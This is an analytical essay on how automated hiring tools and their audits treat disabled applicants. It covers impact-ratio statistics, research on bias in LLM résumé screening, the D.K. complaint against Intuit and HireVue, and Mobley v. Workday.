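The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnicity. They explicitly exclude the duty not to discriminate against disabled people under the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which contains section 504. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), on adverse impact in AI hiring tools, dealt only with Title VII, which does not cover disability. New York City's law on hiring audits requires figures for sex, race and ethnicity but not disability. Applying the four-fifths threshold to disabled applicants therefore extends it beyond the groups it was written for.

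### Five blind applicants

Suppose 2,000 people apply for jobs at a call centre and a tool scores them all. It selects 380 of the 1,900 non-disabled applicants, or 20 per cent, and 18 of the 100 disabled applicants, or 18 per cent. The impact ratio is 0.18 divided by 0.20, or 0.90, so the tool passes. But five of the 100 disabled applicants are blind, and the tool rejects all five.

The ratio doesn't show this because the other 95 disabled applicants did almost as well as everyone else. The tool needs to select only 16 of every 100 disabled applicants to reach 0.80, so it could reject every blind applicant and still pass.

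However, the tool may be even-handed, giving each blind applicant the same 20 per cent chance of success as a non-disabled applicant. If the five decisions are independent, an even-handed tool would reject all five applicants about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power, or 0.33), while a tool that always rejects blind people would do so every time. An auditor who had thought there was a one in ten chance that the tool excluded blind people should now think it about one in four. That is a good reason to investigate, but the audit cannot show whether the tool excludes blind people.

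More applicants would help. With 14 blind applicants, the chance that an even-handed tool would reject them all falls below 5 per cent. But if only one applicant in 400 is blind, as here, the employer would need 5,600 applicants to get 14 blind ones. The 1978 guidelines allow for small numbers by letting agencies consider results over a longer period, or from the same test in similar circumstances elsewhere. A vendor could pool the records of fifty employers, but the combined results could hide a tool that treats blind applicants well for one kind of job and badly for another. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study which found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role.

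Even the ratio for all 100 disabled applicants is less reliable than it looks. A tool that gave disabled and non-disabled applicants the same chance would, by luck alone, select fewer than 16 of the disabled applicants, and so fail, about 13 per cent of the time. A tool that gave disabled applicants only a 15 per cent chance should fail, but it would pass a little over four times in ten.

### Who counts as disabled

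The example so far assumes that the auditor knows who is disabled, but auditors usually don't, because the ADA generally forbids employers to ask about disability before making a job offer. *What is the Point of Fairness?* (Bennett and Keyes, 2019) adds that some people with impairments do not identify as disabled, so disability records will be inconsistent even when someone tries to collect them.

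Undisclosed disability can reverse the result of an audit. Suppose that 200 of the 1,900 applicants recorded as non-disabled had a disability they did not disclose, and that the tool selected only 20 of them, perhaps because they did not have the extra time that others had requested. In total, the tool selected 38 of 300 disabled applicants, or 12.7 per cent, and 360 of 1,700 non-disabled applicants, or 21.2 per cent, so the true impact ratio is 0.60. The tool's decisions have not changed, and an auditor using the employer's records would still calculate 0.90.

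Asking people to disclose more is only a partial answer. Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025), in *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, quote someone whose form asked for a type of disability but had no option for depression, anxiety or panic disorder. To continue, they had to declare falsely that they had no disability. Detailed records also threaten privacy, because some disabilities make people easy to identify even in anonymised data. If an employer published a separate result for its five blind applicants, their colleagues and neighbours might well know who they were.

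Some critics of recruitment software, writing from a disability justice perspective, doubt that better records would be enough. They argue that disabilities vary so much in kind and intensity, and change so much with circumstances, that the usual methods of removing bias obscure differences among disabled people and within one person's life. A woman with multiple sclerosis may type quickly at nine in the morning and hardly at all by three. A dataset will probably contain one typing speed for her, which will look like a fact about her body even though it also depends on the hour and keyboard the employer chose. These critics accept that fair machine learning can reduce some disparities, but they also want designers to start from disabled people's experience and to question the norms behind a test, for example by asking whether the job requires fast typing.

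Any group statistic hides differences among the group's members, as an audit by sex does with women. The problem is worse for disability, because a change that helps one disabled applicant may shut out another. Replacing a written test with a spoken one, for example, may make it easier for a blind applicant but impossible for a deaf one. If about as many disabled applicants gain as lose, their impact ratio will stay about the same.

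### When equal treatment is the wrong test

Bennett and Keyes describe statistical fairness as mostly a matter of whether similar cases that differ only in disability get the same result. Accommodation, however, can require treating people differently. A blind applicant who uses a screen reader, software that reads text aloud, may need 45 minutes for a test that sighted applicants finish in 30. An employer that gives everyone 30 minutes treats them identically but may well be breaking the law.

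The impact ratio avoids part of this difficulty because it compares outcomes and does not require identical treatment. But accommodation affects who appears in the figures. If a personnel officer marks a blind applicant's test by hand, the tool never scores it and the audit may leave it out. The figures also omit people who give up. If twenty blind people open the call centre's application form and fifteen cannot submit it because their screen readers cannot find the button, the auditor will count five blind applicants. The 1978 guidelines partly address this for race and sex by allowing a smaller gap in selection rates to count as adverse impact when the employer has discouraged one group from applying, but somebody still has to look for the people who gave up.

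The ADA's screen-out rule covers tests that screen out "an individual with a disability or a class of individuals with disabilities", so it does not depend on group figures. If a hiring tool marked a blind applicant down for the time her screen reader took, she may have a claim even if disabled applicants as a group did better than everyone else.

### Two systems that developers meant to help

Bennett and Keyes also think that a system can satisfy a fairness test and still harm disabled people. Their two examples use computer vision, software that interprets images.

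The first use is automated diagnosis of autism. Researchers record children whom doctors have diagnosed, then train software to recognise their facial expressions, emotiveness and repetitive movements. They hope this will help other children get a diagnosis sooner. But doctors have been slower to recognise autism in girls and in children from ethnic minorities, so the software may learn that a child who does not resemble a white autistic boy is not autistic. Somebody concerned with fairness would add more girls and children of colour to the data.

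Bennett and Keyes reply that this would leave psychiatrists with the power to diagnose. Psychiatrists already decide whose autism is legitimate, and software would add technical authority to their medical authority, giving families even less say. Bennett and Keyes also doubt that an earlier diagnosis is always better. The label can lead to therapies that aim to change a child's behaviour and that many autistic people regard as harmful, and some people have killed autistic children and called it mercy. They write that giving a child the label "might well be considered death too" unless designers take all this into account.

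This last claim is exaggerated. A diagnosis can bring stigma, but in many places it is also how a child gets speech therapy, help in the classroom or insurance cover. Families are worse off when they wait years for an assessment, and girls and minority children wait longest. Quicker and more even diagnosis is worth having if services follow, but if the child gets only the label, Bennett and Keyes have a strong case. Measuring the software's accuracy in each group would not show whether services follow.

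Their other case is software that tells blind people what objects, faces or expressions are in front of a camera. Developers trained much of it on pictures of white, Western, middle-class surroundings, so it often fails to recognise household objects that are more common in poor or non-Western homes. Training it on more varied pictures would narrow this gap too. But unlike a white cane, the software interprets the surroundings for its user, and people tend to defer to technology even when other information contradicts it. Bennett and Keyes also object that developers of such products treat sight as the best way of knowing the world, when they could work as hard on tools that build on touch and hearing. Face recognition for blind people may make it easier to justify a technology that others already misuse for surveillance.

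The argument is weaker here, because blind people can choose when to use the software. A blind man who uses it to read his post depends less on his neighbours and gives nobody new power over him, except perhaps the company that stores the images. Face recognition in public is more troubling, since bystanders have not consented to it. But giving it up would deprive blind people of information that sighted people get by looking.

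Both cases rest on an argument that Bennett and Keyes take from Anna Lauren Hoffmann, who studies the ethics of data. Hoffmann objects that work on fairness tries to raise disadvantaged people without asking what advantaged people should give up. Such work needs well-defined traits, tends to consider one identity at a time, and concentrates on particular goods, such as jobs, though the norms that exclude a disabled person at work have usually excluded them at school and in hospital as well. Combined identities are hard to test partly because the groups can be too small. An auditor can divide disabled applicants by race, but the call centre's five blind applicants might include only one Black woman, and a selection rate for one person is not useful.

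Bennett and Keyes concede that applying a principle of fairness is better than doing nothing, but they call it "highly dangerous" to put fairness at the centre of discussions about disability and AI. These positions are compatible if the danger is that people will stop at fairness. A company that closes the gap between two groups in its tool's results can announce that it has dealt with bias, and its customers may not ask whether they should use the tool at all.

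### How a definition of disability shapes a system

Auditors usually examine a system after someone has decided what it is for. In *Definition drives design*, Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues (2022) break that earlier decision into the situations the system is meant for, the data it uses, the method that turns the data into results, and the way people use those results. They then imagine what designers would choose under the medical, social and relational models of disability. Under the relational model, which the scholar Alison Kafer developed, disability arises in people's relationships and in the distribution of power, and it is also a political identity around which people can organise.

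They apply these definitions to two imaginary systems for people who use wheelchairs after a spinal cord injury. One system helps patients and healthcare providers agree on priorities for care. The other gathers evidence for officials who decide on disability benefits.

| Definition of disability | Healthcare system | Benefits system |
|---|---|---|
| Medical model | Searches medical records and sensor data for impairments, to guide treatment | Matches medical evidence to the official criteria |
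| Social model | Looks for barriers in the person's surroundings, to guide the choice of devices and changes to access | Looks for barriers to work and daily life, to show what extra help the person needs |
| Relational model | Compares the person's needs with the services and support they can get, to find gaps | Identifies missing resources that money could supply, and suggests other programmes |

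Who benefits depends on how disability is defined. Newman-Griffis and colleagues compare two people. One has a diagnosis of chronic pain but lives almost without restriction thanks to medication and support. The other has severe arthritis that is disabling wherever they have to move about a lot, but lacks a qualifying diagnosis. A benefits system based on the medical model would find evidence of disability for the person with chronic pain and little for the person with arthritis. It could identify diagnoses equally accurately for men and women, or for Black and white claimants, and so pass a fairness audit while missing the person who needs more help. An auditor who identifies disabled people by diagnosis would also put the person with arthritis in the non-disabled comparison group.

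Nobody built the six systems, so the comparison shows what designers could do, not how much difference it would make. Newman-Griffis and colleagues knew of no AI system deliberately based on the relational model. If an agency's files contain nothing about people's homes or communities, its designers cannot use the social or relational model until the agency collects different information. An agency committed to the medical model may also refuse to pay for anything else.

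Some of their advice is more immediately useful. They think it would be inappropriate for software to decide eligibility for benefits, but they would let it help gather evidence. The software should then err towards finding too much, because an official can discard an irrelevant page more easily than notice a missing one. A designer who considered only overall accuracy might miss this, since accuracy counts both mistakes equally.

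### Harms that a selection rate does not record

Wang and colleagues searched mainly computing journals and conferences for work published from 2019 to 2023. They found 423 publications and kept the 76 that discussed algorithmic harm to disabled people in detail. From these they took 175 instances of harm and sorted them using an existing scheme of five categories: representational harm, allocative harm, poor quality of service, interpersonal harm (such as a loss of privacy or control), and societal harm (such as the spread of false beliefs). The first two also appear in the work on algorithmic reparation.

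One wheelchair user in the literature had a computer that unlocked by recognising faces. It recognised her cat but not her, though she could usually make it work by getting out of her wheelchair and onto the floor. A delivery driver with endometriosis had to take bumpy routes that made her condition worse because the platform offered no others. Developers commonly judge automatic captions by word error rate, which counts wrong words but not missing punctuation. Missing punctuation causes deaf viewers more trouble than misspelling does, so a company could improve its score without fixing what its deaf customers complain about.

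Wang and colleagues also identified three harms specific to disability, which the existing scheme had missed:

- Some disabled users cannot check what a system tells them. A blind person may have no way of knowing that the software has mistaken a stranger for a friend.
- Organisations adopt assistive technology in a rush, or force it on people, to meet their legal duties cheaply. An employer might replace a sign language interpreter with poor translation software and count the accommodation as done.
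- Systems make the medical model seem natural, for example when developers set out to detect "abnormal" behaviour.

An audit of selection rates would be unlikely to reveal any of the three. Wang and colleagues observe that quantitative work on fairness concentrates on representational harm and quality of service because these are easier to test. The impact ratio is something of an exception, since it measures how opportunities are allocated.

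The review records what researchers have noticed, and Wang and colleagues warn against reading its counts as real-world frequencies. Allocative harms made up only 10 per cent of the total, but they had favoured publications about individual users, where a wrong caption is more visible than a lost job. Blind and partially sighted people appeared in 23 of the 76 papers, and people with learning or cognitive disabilities in far fewer. One author did all the labelling. The review also largely predates the spread of chatbots and other consumer AI.

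Statistical fairness tests miss some harms that disabled people describe to researchers. Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 19 disabled people about job interviews that AI conducts or scores. The participants thought these job interviews favoured conventional ways of behaving and widened the gap between what employers know about applicants and what applicants know about employers. They also complained of lost autonomy and privacy. With only 19 participants, the study cannot show how common these experiences are, but some of the complaints would apply even to successful candidates. If a disabled applicant lets software analyse her face because she sees no alternative, and then gets the job, her hiring improves the employer's impact ratio despite her loss of privacy.

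### Why count at all

A rejected applicant sees only her own rejection, usually without reasons. Only someone with the records of many applicants can see that a tool rejects people like her more often, and statistics showing this can start an investigation or support a lawsuit. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows (2026) argues that until Congress passes new laws, civil rights law is one of the few ways to hold anyone accountable for automated hiring. She relies on disparate impact law, which lets workers challenge a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately excludes one group. Such a claim normally requires statistics. If an employer has kept none and employs few people from a group, the 1978 guidelines let agencies infer adverse impact from the missing records.

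The US government is retreating from this approach. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's interpretations, including the guidelines, rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The EEOC planned to repeal its interpretive parts of the guidelines in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Employers would still have reason to keep counting because, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out, they can be liable for disparate impact even without the guidelines.

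The legal opinion concerns Title VII, so it leaves in place the ADA's separate rule on screening out disabled applicants. But employers that stop calculating selection rates by race and sex are unlikely to start calculating them for disability. People who find audits inadequate for disabled applicants have different reasons from the government's, and they would lose evidence if the government succeeded. Bennett and Keyes's criticisms are best read as reasons to ask further questions after an audit, and their concession about inaction supports this reading.

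Auditors can also use methods that suit small groups better, so the call centre does not have to wait for 14 blind applicants. It could pay a dozen blind people to take the assessment with their own screen readers and see where they get stuck. It could also run the same answers through the tool twice, with and without the pauses that a screen reader causes, much as researchers test language models for bias by changing one detail of a CV. If the score falls when the pauses appear, the tool is penalising screen reader use, and the employer has learned more than it would from years of selection rates. Blind testers are also more likely than the vendor to know which pauses to try.

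## Do automated hiring tools treat disabled applicants worse than employers do?

Employers often use more than one tool. The call centre might let software rank the résumés, send the top hundred applicants a timed test, and ask the best thirty to record video answers before a manager meets anyone. The best comparison with human employers covers only the résumé ranking, where the software seems to discriminate less than people do. There is no such comparison for the timed test or the video answers, and some disabled applicants cannot get through them at all.

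### Ranking résumés

A ranking tool compares each application with the job description and advances those that score highest. Employers increasingly use large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, to rank applications. An application can reveal a disability even if nobody asks about one, for example through an award, a society membership or a gap in employment.

*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when disability-related awards were added, though extra awards should have helped. Instructions to be fair reduced the bias, but such instructions do not always work. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) describes tests for race and sex bias in which simple warnings against bias failed once the prompt contained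 realistic context.

*The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) tested five models by giving them three candidates for the same job. The candidates had the same name, race, sex and qualifications, but one reported a disability, one reported none and one declined to answer. All five models chose the candidate without a disability most often. Declining to answer gave little protection, and GPT-4o-mini chose candidates who declined even less often than those who reported a disability. Mistral-7B's explanation for its choice included the statement that the candidate without a disability had "built a career without needing accommodations". Because the models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, the experiment shows which candidates they favor but not how often that preference would change the outcome when qualifications differ.

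In the United States, employers with federal contracts have asked applicants whether they have a disability and promised, on the same form, to keep the answer from anyone making hiring decisions. An employer that passed the form to a ranking tool would break that promise. A tool is more likely to pick up signs of a disability from the résumé, such as a disability-related award. Applicants can delete these signs, but deleting an award also means losing credit for it.

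### Timed tests and games

Luria, Scherer and colleagues (2024) asked 17 disabled people to try up to eight simulated hiring tests and then interviewed them for *Screened Out*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation. Eleven did hourly work or planned to look for it, and six were lawyers or law students.

Seven of the participants had vision disabilities. Only one of them could complete an attention test that involved identifying which way pictures pointed when shown in rapid succession. Two completed an arithmetic game in which sums appeared on different parts of the screen, and they scored in the 1st and 3rd percentiles. An employer would have concluded that they were bad at arithmetic, even though most of the blind and low-vision participants reported that their screen readers could not interpret the tests. In another game, players inflated a virtual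 balloon that would eventually burst. One blind participant managed to play it by having the screen reader recognise text in an image of the screen and then simulate mouse clicks. Few applicants would know how to do that, and most jobs don't require it.

Seven participants with cognitive disabilities took a test of workplace judgement, which described 18 situations and gave four possible responses to each. One could not finish, four scored in the bottom quarter, and the other two scored in the 67th and 72nd percentiles, so even within this small group a cognitive disability did not predict the result.

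Better design would help with crowded screens and unlabelled buttons, but less with the questions themselves. Personality tests often ask about general traits that have little to do with the job and are closely linked to autism, depression and anxiety, according to the ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties organisation. An autistic applicant could therefore fail by answering honestly, even if they could read every question easily.

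Extra time is a common accommodation. Luria and colleagues used two websites, one of which offered only a setting for 25 per cent more time, while the other offered nothing. Participants who looked for a way to request accommodations could not find one. Both websites were test-preparation sites that imitate commercial assessments, and the researchers could not check how closely they matched what employers buy. Employers may handle requests better than a practice site does.

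In *Working with the Machine*, a report for the American Foundation for the Blind, Shock and Silverman (2026) surveyed 362 people who had recently looked for work, 251 of them disabled, about their job applications. About 42 per cent had been through an automated test or interview, and disabled people were no less likely to have had one. Among those who described one, 10 per cent of disabled candidates and 5 per cent of the others ran out of time, while 15 per cent and 5 per cent had some other problem. Each 5 per cent figure represents only three people. The difference in running out of time could easily be chance, but the difference in other problems is harder to attribute to chance.

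The individual accounts are more informative. A blind contractor had to take an English test that sternly warned against having any other program open, so the contractor closed the screen reader and hired a friend to click the buttons. The employer presumably wanted to prevent cheating, but its rule also excluded the software a blind person would need to do the work. Its records would show a completed test with no sign of a problem.

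### Recorded video interviews

In the interviews that Kameswaran and colleagues studied, candidates log in and answer a fixed set of questions, each with a strict time limit. Software measures eye contact, pitch, word choice and similar features, and uses data on earlier successful candidates to turn them into scores for qualities such as excitement. If few of those earlier candidates had a speech impairment or avoided eye contact, the software will have learned that good candidates sound and look a certain way. One autistic participant expected that it "would dock me points for those autistic traits". A wheelchair user whose speech and face are typical might lose no points.

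HireVue, whose marketing video the researchers showed to participants, announced in 2021 that it had stopped scoring facial expressions. The practice continued, since the simulated interview in *Screened Out* also analysed facial expressions. Kameswaran and colleagues also report that some platforms try to detect disability automatically, though they could not establish how. Such a feature could take away an applicant's choice whether to disclose a disability.

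Disabled applicants can also lose out when there is no interviewer. One participant has days of brain fog and relies on asking the interviewer to clarify a question. Another, who is dyslexic, praised an employer that had sent the questions in advance and allowed breaks. A sympathetic manager can quickly agree to such requests, whereas a recording platform can offer only what its designers built in. A participant who walks with a limp notices whether interviewers offer the lift as well as the stairs and uses this to judge whether to work there, but a recorded interview gives no such clues.

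Human interviewers can also treat disabled applicants badly. One man with a mobility disability said interviewers wanted to talk about his back instead of the job. A few participants liked being able to record interviews at home, where the space was accessible, at a time that suited them.

Nine of the 19 participants had taken an AI interview, and none had succeeded with one, but most applicants for most jobs fail. The other ten responded to the marketing video and the researchers' explanation of how scoring works. Nobody in the study reported being deaf, which is a serious gap in research about software that scores speech. The study is good evidence of how these interviews can go wrong for disabled people, but it cannot show what scores they get.

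Some applicants do not reach the first question. One of Shock and Silverman's respondents had to submit a video showing a 270-degree view of their face, but they could not hold a phone or turn their head to the right, so a caregiver had to help. An applicant without a caregiver might have had to give up.

### How much human employers discriminate

Researchers use correspondence experiments to measure discrimination by employers. They send out made-up applications that are alike except that some mention a trait such as a disability, and count the replies. Because the qualifications match, a difference in replies reflects how employers reacted to the disability.

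*The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021) combined the results of nearly all such experiments from 2005 to 2020, covering many kinds of discrimination in several countries. Disabled applicants received 41 per cent fewer positive responses than equally qualified applicants without a disability, and Black applicants received 32 per cent fewer than white ones. A 2018 experiment by Mason Ameri and colleagues found a smaller disability gap of 26 per cent.

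Some employers may dislike disabled people, while others expect them to produce less or cost more. A research summary hosted by RIETI, a Japanese economics institute, describes disabled people as the group employers discriminate against most, but does not settle how much assumptions about their productivity explain this. The motive makes little difference to the rejected applicant, and the ADA does not excuse an employer who rejects a qualified person on a guess that they will cost too much.

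### The same question put to 29 language models

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, May 2026) is the largest comparison of this kind so far. The researchers generated 100 imaginary candidates for each of 177 American occupations and made eight versions of each résumé, varying the candidate's sex, race (Black or white) and whether the candidate reported a disability. Each of 29 models then made 70,800 choices, each time having to pick one of two differently qualified candidates. The researchers used regression to separate the effect of disability from the effects of education, experience and skills.

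The result is expressed as a log discrimination ratio. If employers invite 100 of 1,000 non-disabled applicants to interview but only 59 of 1,000 equally qualified disabled applicants, the ratio is 0.59 and its natural logarithm is about −0.53. Zero means equal treatment, a negative value means a penalty for disabled applicants, and a positive value means an advantage. For the models, the ratio compares how often each of two otherwise identical candidates would win. At a ratio of 0.94, the disabled candidate would win about 48 of 100 comparisons, against 37 at the human ratio of 0.59.

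| Who chose | Log ratio | Penalty for disabled candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Human employers in correspondence experiments | −0.53 | 41% |
| 20 models after post-training | −0.06 | 6% |
| Matched pairs, before post-training | −0.03 | 3% |
| Matched pairs, after post-training | −0.09 | 8% |

The last two rows compare models before and after post-training, also called alignment. Developers first train a model to predict text, mostly from the internet. In post-training, they train it further on selected examples and feedback so that it follows instructions and behaves as people want. Wang, Shen and Thaler compared ten post-trained models with their earlier versions. Each pair had the same underlying design, so the researchers attribute the difference to post-training. The penalty rose from about 3 per cent before post-training to about 8 per cent after it. They describe this as a worsening of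 152 per cent, which is accurate but sounds more dramatic than a rise of about five percentage points.

Before post-training, the models also largely ignored qualifications, so their small disability penalty is no sign of fairness. Post-training raised the weight they gave to education, experience and skills by 235 to 352 per cent, which is more than it raised the weight they gave to disability. According to the study's figures, reporting a disability reduced a candidate's chances as much as having about nineteen months less education before post-training, and about eleven months less after it. Post-training therefore increased the disability penalty but made it smaller relative to the weight given to qualifications. For women and Black candidates, it instead increased a small advantage roughly fivefold.

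To find out why disability fared worst, Wang, Shen and Thaler examined the post-training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample whose developers had published all of it. Among about 110,000 examples meant to teach safe behaviour, 4.6 per cent mentioned disability, 5.8 per cent gender and 5.1 per cent race. The gap was wider in examples that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34 per cent less often than gender and 40 per cent less often than race. The researchers also found that post-training changed Olmo's internal processing in a way that favoured women and Black candidates more than disabled ones.

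This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin because it comes from only three groups in one family of models. Researchers could test it next by adding examples about disability to Olmo's post-training data and checking whether the penalty shrinks. If it does, developers would have an inexpensive remedy.

The post-trained models penalised a reported disability more heavily, by about 11 per cent, when neither candidate had any work experience. Many disabled people have had trouble getting a first job, so the larger penalty would fall on those who most need an employer to take a chance on them. The penalty was also larger in occupations where disabled people are more common.

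### What models write about disabled candidates

*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) examined what models write about disabled candidates. The researchers asked six models to write conversations between two hiring managers discussing an applicant for a job as a school teacher or software developer. The 47 candidate profiles included people who were blind, were autistic or had cerebral palsy, in various combinations with gender, nationality and caste. Each model wrote five conversations for each profile and job, for a total of 2,820.

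They looked for eight kinds of harm, including treating a disabled adult as incapable, valuing someone mainly as a token of diversity, and crediting someone with special powers. People labelled 165 conversations, and a version of GPT-5, whose labels had agreed well with theirs, did the rest. At least one harm appeared in 99.7 per cent of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3 per cent of those about candidates with no stated identity.

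In one conversation, a manager wondered how a blind woman could control a classroom. In another, a manager hoped that an autistic developer would be "someone who writes bug-free code". This sounds kinder, but it is also a stereotype, and it sets a standard the developer is bound to miss. Commercial filters for toxic language flagged none of the conversations, so an employer relying on such filters would have had no warning.

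The 99.7 per cent figure reflects a good deal besides hostility to disabled people, since the same labels find harm in two in five conversations about a candidate with no stated identity. The labels also count some remarks that an applicant might welcome. One manager's offer of assistive technology and a dedicated assistant counted as a harm because the candidate had not asked for help. Counting such offers is partly justified, because managers who talk only about a blind man's screen reader are neglecting his qualifications. But a manager who never thought about screen readers would score better on this measure and might be a worse employer.

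Phutane and colleagues did not record whom the managers hired, and a model's words may not match its choices. They found that the three harms not specific to disability, such as tokenism, increased by 10 to 51 per cent when a disabled candidate was also, for example, a woman or a Dalit (a member of a caste that Indian society historically confined to stigmatised work). Wang, Shen and Thaler, who did study choices, found no significant extra penalty for belonging to two disadvantaged groups. On their figures, the post-trained models would pick a disabled Black woman about 14 per cent more often than an equally qualified white man without a disability. Someone committed to intersectionality might expect the opposite, but their study did not include caste, which might matter more.

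The results for sex are also inconsistent. The post-trained models chose women 13 per cent more often than equally qualified men. But when Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries from matched résumés, the male versions got estimates that were on average 1 to 3 per cent higher in every test. Some of this gap came from stereotyped descriptions the researchers had added, such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men. A tool that is nearly neutral when it chooses between a disabled and a non-disabled candidate could also treat them differently when it suggests a salary or summarises a career.

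### Do applicants gain from the smaller penalty?

A penalty of 6 per cent is much smaller than one of 26 or 41 per cent. If an employer replaced a typical recruiter with one of these models and changed nothing else, disabled applicants would probably get more interviews. People who object to automated hiring in principle should take this argument for the software seriously.

But the experiment differs from ordinary hiring. Every résumé included personal details in which the candidate reported either a disability or none. Many real applicants would never do this. American Foundation for the Blind research found that some disabled people disclose early in the hiring process, some late and some not at all. The résumés also did not name the disability, so the average may hide differences between conditions, such as a large penalty for schizophrenia and none for diabetes. A commercial product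 adds its own instructions, cut-off scores and data to the underlying model, and may remove personal details before the model processes the résumé. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, already have successors.

Employers may also add software without replacing anyone. If a model with a 6 per cent penalty for disabled applicants chooses which applications a recruiter sees, and the recruiter then discriminates as much as before, disabled applicants would succeed at 0.94 × 0.59, or about 55 per cent, of the rate of others, compared with 59 per cent with the recruiter alone. To help them, the model has to take over the decision in which the recruiter discriminates, but a manager will usually still make the final choice.

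A small penalty could also do more harm if many employers apply it. Wang, Shen and Thaler point out that human discrimination, at least in large studies of race, is concentrated in a minority of firms, which regulators can in principle tackle one by one. Applicants may also happen to apply to firms that don't discriminate. If employers all use the same few models, applicants may face the same penalty wherever they apply.

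The answer depends on whether hiring decisions are independent of one another. Suppose an applicant without a disability has a 10 per cent chance of an interview for each job and applies for 20 jobs. The chance of at least one interview is 88 per cent. If every employer separately reduces a disabled applicant's chance by 6 per cent, from 10 to 9.4 per cent, the chance of at least one interview falls to 86 per cent. It falls further, to 81 per cent, if one employer in five rejects all disabled applicants and the rest treat them the same as other applicants.

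The assumptions fail if twenty employers buy the same tool and it marks down the same applicant each time for the same line in her résumé, leaving her one chance instead of twenty. An average penalty of 6 per cent might mean that every customer of one vendor rejects the same few disabled people while other disabled applicants lose nothing. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over hiring tools, also centres on repeated rejection through one company's software.

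The post-trained models all favoured women, but they differed on disability, and some favoured disabled candidates. Applicants could therefore do better with one vendor's tool than with another's. Employers could choose a model that does not penalise disabled applicants if vendors published results for disability, but few vendors have any reason to do so while the audit rules cover only race and sex.

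The most important omission is accommodation, which Wang, Shen and Thaler discuss but did not test. A model that picked disabled candidates half the time would have a log ratio of zero, but the employer could still give them all a timed game that screen readers can't read. The deaf applicant in Missouri had already worked in a McDonald's kitchen, so a model might well have ranked his résumé near the top, but he would still have needed an interpreter for the interview.

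## Whom can a rejected disabled applicant hold to account?

If a restaurant manager refuses a deaf applicant an interpreter, the applicant knows who refused and can name the restaurant in a complaint. An applicant whom software ranked 140th out of 200 gets a rejection email and may not know that the employer used software, which company made it, or what in her application lowered her score. American law gives her a claim against the employer, and since 2024 one federal court has let applicants pursue the software company as well, but she can't use either option unless she finds out what happened.

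### The test for screening out

Under the ADA's screening-out rule, the applicant must first show that she has a disability, that she is qualified for the job, and that the test screened her out, or tended to, because of her disability. She doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to exclude her. The employer must then show that the test, as used, is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, and that she could not meet the standard with a reasonable accommodation.

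In *Bates v. United Parcel Service* (2007), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled on a hearing test that UPS required all its delivery drivers to pass. Federal rules required the test only for drivers of heavier vehicles. The court held that the deaf employees who sued had to prove that they could do the essential parts of the job, including driving safely, and that UPS had to justify the test.

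Suppose a blind woman fails the call centre's 30-minute test because her screen reader slows her down. She would have to show that she can handle calls and that the time limit excluded her. The employer would have to explain why the 30-minute limit matters for answering calls and why 45 minutes would not do. An employer that bought the test ready-made may not be able to explain this.

A related rule requires employers to choose and give tests so that the results reflect an applicant's skills, not her impaired hearing, sight or speech, unless the job needs those abilities. The rule closely fits software that scores recorded speech.

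### D.K.'s interview at Intuit

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and others used both rules against Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, and HireVue, which supplied its video interviews. They complained to the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC on behalf of D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who had worked for Intuit every tax season since late 2019. The account below is her side, from the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025).

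D.K. earned a bonus every year, and in 2021 Intuit promoted her to help a team of about 400 tax advisers. Her one weak score came from software that measured how closely she followed a script on calls. It misinterpreted her deaf accent and recorded deviations she had not made. Her supervisors told her that nothing could be done about the measurement, and Intuit moved her from calls to text chat.

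In 2023 she joined the company's accessibility team and warned its chair that HireVue's interviews might exclude disabled applicants. The next year her manager encouraged her to apply for a management job, and Intuit sent her a HireVue interview. The invitation gave an address for technical support but none for accommodations. She asked for a human captioner anyway. Intuit replied that she could turn on HireVue's subtitles, but she found no such option. She had to answer about a dozen video questions using her browser's automatic captions. Intuit rejected her in August 2024. In September she received feedback advising her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

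D.K.'s claim that Intuit failed to accommodate her is the stronger one, because it depends on what she asked for and what she got, and she has the emails. Her claim about scoring is harder to prove. The ACLU cites research in which speech recognition got, on average, half the words of deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers wrong. But D.K. has not seen a score, and she inferred that software had produced the feedback from its return address and generic wording. HireVue has denied that Intuit used any AI-based assessment in the interview. She cannot check this, but an agency investigating the complaint can demand the records.

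The ACLU also argues that the software probably marked her down for being both Deaf and Indigenous, which it calls "intersectional discrimination". Sins Invalid's first principle makes the same point, but a lawyer still has to plead the disability and race claims under separate federal statutes.

### Suing the software company

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty with a finance degree, and he has depression and anxiety. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that took applications through Workday, a personnel software company, and he says every one of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, 55 minutes after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability.

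Workday answered that it only supplies software. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because it gave too little support for treating Workday as an employer or something similar, but she let Mobley file another. The EEOC then filed a brief supporting him.

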